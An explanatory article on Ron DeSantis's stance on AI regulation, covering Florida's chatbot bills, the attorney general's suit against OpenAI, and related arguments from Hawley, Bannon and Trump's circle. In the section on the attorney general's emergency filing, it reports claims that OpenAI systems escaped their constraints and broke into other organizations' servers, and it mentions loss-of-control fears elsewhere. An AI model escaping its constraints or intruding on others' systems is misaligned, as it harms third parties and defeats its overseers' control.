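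Republican Erin Grall, the only senator to vote against SB 2-D, thought it did too little. She said it weakened protections for parents and had "lulled" them into believing that the state was protecting their children. The 45-day grace period and the narrower definition partly support her criticism. She also called it "despicable" that advertising for the bill, which DeSantis had shared, portrayed its opponents as Epstein sympathizers.

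The House has since changed its position, though mainly for other reasons. Sam Garrison, who agreed with Perez in April, became speaker in November 2026 and urged members to act urgently on AI (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*, 2026). In the same speech, he warned of AI systems that improve themselves until humans can no longer control them (The Miami Focal, *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings*, 2026). He created a committee on advanced technology.

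Democrats may also support a new chatbot bill. Their House leader, Christine Hunschofsky, filed a bill in December 2025 that would have required companion chatbots to carry a warning that they may not suit some minors. But the next regular session opens in March 2027, after DeSantis has left office, so his successor will decide whether to sign any bill that passes then.

### Uthmeier's action against OpenAI

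While the bill was stalled, Attorney General James Uthmeier, a DeSantis appointee, took action against OpenAI under existing law. By April 2026 he had opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT had interacted with the man suspected of a shooting at Florida State University. According to Rohrer (2026), *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, he sued the company on 1 June.

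On 8 September, Uthmeier called for new laws with criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in criminal activity (Perry, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, 9 September 2026). Criminal law usually depends on what someone knew or intended, and a chatbot has no intent that a prosecutor could prove in the ordinary way. Legislators would have to decide what a company's managers must have known for the company to be liable, such as whether they had seen warnings and released the product anyway.

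Three weeks later, Florida's attorney general asked a state court in Highlands County for an emergency order barring OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without guardrails from a third party, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, reported that he cited harm to minors as well as incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints and broken into other organizations' servers.

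This request is stricter than anything in DeSantis's bill, SB 482, which would have left the choice to parents. The order Uthmeier seeks would keep a 17-year-old from using ChatGPT for chemistry homework even if her parents approved. It would apply only to OpenAI, however, so she could still use Gemini. The lawsuit may still influence other states. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026) that, whether or not Florida wins, other plaintiffs can copy its approach and legislators can use the lawsuit to identify chatbot features they might prohibit.

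## Why does he say AI threatens human dignity, and who on the right agrees?

DeSantis says that God gave human beings a status that no machine can share, and that people should not let AI take their place. This argument applies to adults as well as children, and it could hold even if AI took nobody's job. Others on the populist right (conservatives who claim to speak for ordinary workers and families against elites, including large technology companies) make similar arguments. Trump and his allies think the fears are exaggerated or stirred up for political gain.

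### The argument from God-given rights

DeSantis first drew on the Declaration of Independence. WUWF's *Gov. DeSantis eyes AI plan* (2025) reports that on 28 July 2025 he called AI "the biggest issue that's facing our society" and worried about "our ability to live and pursue happiness," which he connected with the founding fathers. In Jupiter that December, probably on the 15th, he cited the Declaration's claim that rights come from a creator, saying that God had endowed human beings, not machines, with rights and that people must reject the "transhumanist strain." Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits, though its critics use the word more loosely. The same month he told Breitbart, a right-wing news site, that he was a "human exceptionalist."

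He has never set the argument out in steps, but his remarks fit together roughly like this:

1. God made human beings in his image and gave rights to them, not to machines.
2. Because of that standing, people should think for themselves, govern themselves and keep the central place in society.
3. Some uses of AI push people out of that place, and some of the people developing AI do not mind.
4. Therefore the public should reject those uses, and should not leave the decision to the developers.

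The claim about rights supports some conclusions about machines. If a chatbot has no rights, its owner does it no wrong by switching it off, and nobody has to weigh its interests against a child's. But the claim doesn't show that automating work is wrong. Washing machines have no rights either, and hardly anyone thinks it was an affront to human dignity when they took over work that used to take many women a whole day each week.

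DeSantis's argument from rights to jobs needs another premise, that people need work for more than the money. As a Catholic, he could find that premise in *Laborem Exercens*, a 1981 encyclical in which Pope John Paul II taught that people fulfill themselves as human beings through work. But this teaching would protect the chance to do worthwhile work, not any particular job. An accountant who can't find any work might lose dignity, but not one who moves from checking ledgers to advising clients.

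The argument is stronger for judgment. People can pay someone to do their laundry and lose nothing important, but if they let someone else form their opinions, they no longer have opinions of their own. A voter who asks a chatbot whom to choose and follows its suggestion has given up the judgment that self-government depends on. In The Villages, DeSantis said that "we cannot turn it all over to machines" and expect things to work out, as Route Fifty's *‘Age of darkness and deceit’* reported. One of his proposals that day would have made attorneys certify whether they had used AI to write a legal brief.

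Someone who does not believe in God could accept most of this, because many secular people also argue that people matter and chatbots don't. The religious premise would make a difference if an AI system could one day suffer. Under DeSantis's premise the system would still have no rights, but someone who thinks suffering matters wherever it occurs would want to examine the evidence before deciding.

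### A life of leisure on a basic income

Some people in the technology industry expect AI to create so much wealth that nobody will need a job. Musk, for example, has predicted that work will become optional. DeSantis told Breitbart that a future of leisure on universal basic income was unlikely and that it worried him.

The cost supports his first point for now. Paying each of about 265 million American adults $1,000 a month, which few people could live on, would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year, nearly half of federal spending. If AI did most of the work, the country might become rich enough to pay much more. But Congress would then have to tax the owners of the AI and give the money to everyone else, and those owners could afford to lobby heavily against it.

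His worry about how people would live is harder to test. Altman helped fund a trial that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group received $50 a month. Those who got the larger payment worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group, so the money did not make them idle. But they could still find jobs and knew the payments would stop, so the trial can't show what people would do if no employer needed them.

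Millions of Floridians live without paid work, and few residents of The Villages, a huge retirement community, would agree that they have lost their dignity. DeSantis could reply that they earned their retirement through decades of work, a chance that a 22-year-old on a basic income would never have.

### Deepfakes and self-government

DeSantis also thinks that deepfakes could bring a crisis for self-government. Route Fifty reported that he feared AI in general would bring "an age of darkness and deceit" if the state did not deal with it in "an intelligent and proper way," though the first phrase is often quoted in connection with deepfakes.

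Deepfakes are still the clearest way it could happen. Voters can hold a governor to account only if they can find out what he has said and done, and a convincing fake could persuade them that he took a bribe. Fakes can also protect the guilty, because once everyone knows how easy they are to make, a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim it was made with AI. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend."

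In June 2023 DeSantis's own presidential campaign posted a video attacking Trump that mixed real photographs with what appeared to be AI-made pictures of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the government scientist whom many conservatives blame for pandemic restrictions. In 2024 DeSantis signed a law that requires a disclaimer on political advertisements that use AI to show a real person doing something that never happened, if the aim is to harm a candidate or mislead voters about a ballot measure.

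The evidence from elections so far is less alarming than his warning. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought people could have produced much of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. But fake video has become far more convincing since then, and counting fakes doesn't measure how many voters have stopped believing real recordings.

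### The exchange with Sam Altman

DeSantis's attack on Altman in October 2026 combined his complaints about who controls AI and what its developers believe. The interviewer on Politico's *Decoded* podcast had asked Altman how his views on AI rules differed from those of Anthropic and Amodei. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and of "people having the agency." He would not accept severe restrictions even if they guaranteed no scams and no major hacks, because he thought people would do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm with AI.

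He also said that people should accept "bounded risks" that they understand, but not "the really catastrophic risk," in which he included a serious loss of control to AI. The headlines mostly left out this limit. Slashdot's *Sam Altman* (2026) reproduced the passage in which he described the view he was arguing against, that AI is so dangerous that a single lab in San Francisco should hold it and hand out the benefits. He called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off."

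Speaking in West Palm Beach, DeSantis said in reply to Altman, "I didn't think he got elected to make that decision for us." He added that citizens should be looking to protect people from harm as the technology develops. International Business Times' *DeSantis Criticizes OpenAI's Altman Over Comments Accepting 'Some Bad Things' From AI* (2026) gives the date of the remarks only as a Tuesday. It was probably 6 October, since Turner's story about them was out by Monday the 12th.

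Altman and DeSantis both say they are defending ordinary people against a small group with too much power. Altman thinks tight restrictions would create such a group, while DeSantis thinks Altman already belongs to one.

Altman's willingness to accept some harm is a weak objection by itself, because every government accepts some too. Florida allows driving, for example, although about 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year. DeSantis's point about elections is better, because voters can remove the legislators who set speed limits but can't remove Altman. But it doesn't prove that DeSantis's own policy should win, because voters also elected Trump and the Florida House that refused to hear DeSantis's bill.

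DeSantis then questioned whether AI improves health care. He said most businesses would not pay what AI companies were asking unless they could make money from the tools, as hospitals and insurers can. He thought this left "the patient getting lost in the shuffle." His argument is a reason to ask who gains from medical AI, not evidence that patients do worse.

He then called many AI developers "transhumanists" who were "perfectly comfortable" with people regarding AI systems as sentient, or even with AI "displacing our central role as human beings." He has some grounds for this. In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Altman predicted that people would merge with machines and become the first species to design its own descendants. But a transhumanist who wants people to live to 150 with better memories still cares about human beings. DeSantis was describing a more extreme view, that machines may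 rightly replace us, and he didn't indicate how many developers hold it.

### Hawley, Bannon and the fear of losing control

DeSantis has warned against handing over control since July 2025, when he said in Jacksonville that Florida couldn't "turn the reins over to a bunch of tech overlords," as Florida Politics reported. Both that remark and the one about turning everything over to machines describe people giving control away. Many AI researchers also fear that a system could take or keep control against its builders' wishes. DeSantis hasn't clearly described that danger in any known remarks, though Uthmeier cited escaped OpenAI systems when he asked a court to restrict the company.

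Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, made a fuller argument than DeSantis has in a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in early September 2025, the same week that DeSantis spoke in Dallas. Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *ICYMI* (2025) gives long extracts. Hawley said that America was founded on the worth and liberty of the "common man," that transhumanism rejects his worth, and that AI threatens his liberty by giving more power to people who already have the most. He cited Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs and predicted "millions of Americans out of work," while DeSantis has said only that AI could put many people out of work.

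Hawley's religious argument, unlike DeSantis's, also gives a direct reason to object to a few companies controlling AI, whether or not they take anyone's job. People are "creatures—not gods," he said, and because there is only one God, no person or class of people may rule over the rest. He also said that human limits are good because frailty teaches humility and suffering teaches compassion. That claim is harder to defend because, taken at face value, it would count against curing a disease. Hawley therefore needs some way to distinguish healing people from trying to transcend human nature.

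Hawley's proposed laws are tougher than Florida's. The GUARD Act, which he introduced with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in October 2025, would bar minors from AI companions and require companies to check users' ages. DeSantis's bill would have let minors use them with a parent's consent. Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act with another Democrat, Mark Warner, that November. It would make large companies report to the Department of Labor on layoffs caused by AI and on jobs they leave unfilled because of it. Companies would have to judge for themselves whether AI was the cause, but the reports would provide the kind of information DeSantis turned down when he vetoed Florida's study of AI and jobs.

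Hawley and Blumenthal had also introduced a bill that September to make developers submit advanced AI to federal testing, including tests for the risk that people could lose control of it. None of the three bills had become law by 5 October 2026, when Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Congress had yet to pass a law on AI. Any bill Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

Steve Bannon goes further than either man. Niquette and Cook wrote in *AI is powering Trump’s economy, but American voters are getting worried* (2025) that he had "all but declared war on AI" for economic, political and religious reasons. His podcast has a "transhumanism editor," Joe Allen. In October 2025 Bannon signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that can outperform people at nearly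 everything). The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported it.

| | Main harm feared | Moral ground | Remedy | Fears that humans will lose control of AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSantis | AI displaces people from work, thought and self-government | God gave rights to people, not machines | State laws, mainly to protect children and consumers | Partly: he fears people will hand control to machines or companies |
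| Hawley | Ordinary people lose jobs and liberty to a powerful few | People are equal under one God | Federal laws on job reporting, minors' chatbots and testing | Yes, as a risk the government should test for |
| Bannon | Companies discard workers, and AI escapes human control | Economic, political and religious | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Yes |

### Republicans who think the fears are exaggerated

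Trump answered the warnings in September 2026, after several AI executives had called for slower development. Duster (2026) reported on the 13th, in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, that he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen. The next day he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, but insisted that he was not downplaying the risk (ABC7 Chicago, *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk*, 2026). He also said that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). A week later he said that robots would not be attacking people any time soon (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026). He took a small step at the end of the month, when AI executives signed an agreement at the White House to set voluntary safety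 standards.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, attributed the alarm over AI to politics. After Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives," Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Representative Greg Steube, a Florida Republican, is also among those who think the fears are exaggerated or politically driven.

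Sacks's accusation reflects a reasonable concern that large AI companies might welcome strict rules because smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. But a warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to gain. The accusation also does little to weaken DeSantis's argument about dignity, which doesn't rely on what AI companies say about their own products. It is a better reply to people who repeat the companies' job forecasts, as DeSantis sometimes does.

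A White House official told Niquette and Cook that AI would help American workers rather than replace them, and that leading the world in AI would create jobs and lower prices. Trump's aides also argue that the United States must stay ahead of China. Someone who shares DeSantis's belief in God-given rights could find this last argument persuasive, since the Chinese government does not recognize such rights and would gain power if it had the best AI.

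Free-market conservatives object on different grounds. In *Governor DeSantis Should Champion AI Innovation—Not Regulate It*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Mark Jamison (2025) recalled that DeSantis reopened Florida early in the pandemic because he trusted people to manage their own affairs, and asked why the state was now drifting toward the habits of California and New York. This is also an argument from dignity, because respecting people includes letting them choose their own tools. It applies well to an adult who wants AI to write her letters, but poorly to a 13-year-old or to a worker whose employer chooses for him.

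Gulker, Moore and Scribner, analysts at the libertarian Reason Foundation, argued in September 2025 that legislators were writing bills to solve "guesses of future problems." They wanted Florida to punish bad conduct whether or not it involved AI. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier's lawsuit against OpenAI partly follows that advice. It accuses the company of deceptive practices, including concealing serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to children, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The drawback of this approach is that courts usually act after someone has been hurt.

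### Whom would DeSantis trust to regulate AI?

DeSantis does not want AI companies to regulate themselves, but he wrote on X, no later than June 2026, "I doubt Democrats will produce good policy re: AI." The Western Journal reported that he put much of the blame on his own party, which he said had let Democrats benefit from public concern because it had no "sensible framework" of its own. He added that letting "transhumanists in Silicon Valley" do what they want was neither acceptable nor politically viable.

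He returned to the subject in September. The conservative website Twitchy said his comments criticized Democratic plans for AI oversight and emphasized balanced regulation and personal security (Jacob B. (2026), in *DeSantis Comments on Suggestion of Democrat AI Oversight*, 13 September).

In June 2026, DeSantis did not rule out a federal law with proper safeguards, but it is unclear whom he would trust to write one. He doubts the Democrats' judgment on AI, and Trump considers the controls DeSantis wants unnecessary. The remaining option is state legislation, but his term as governor ends in January 2027.
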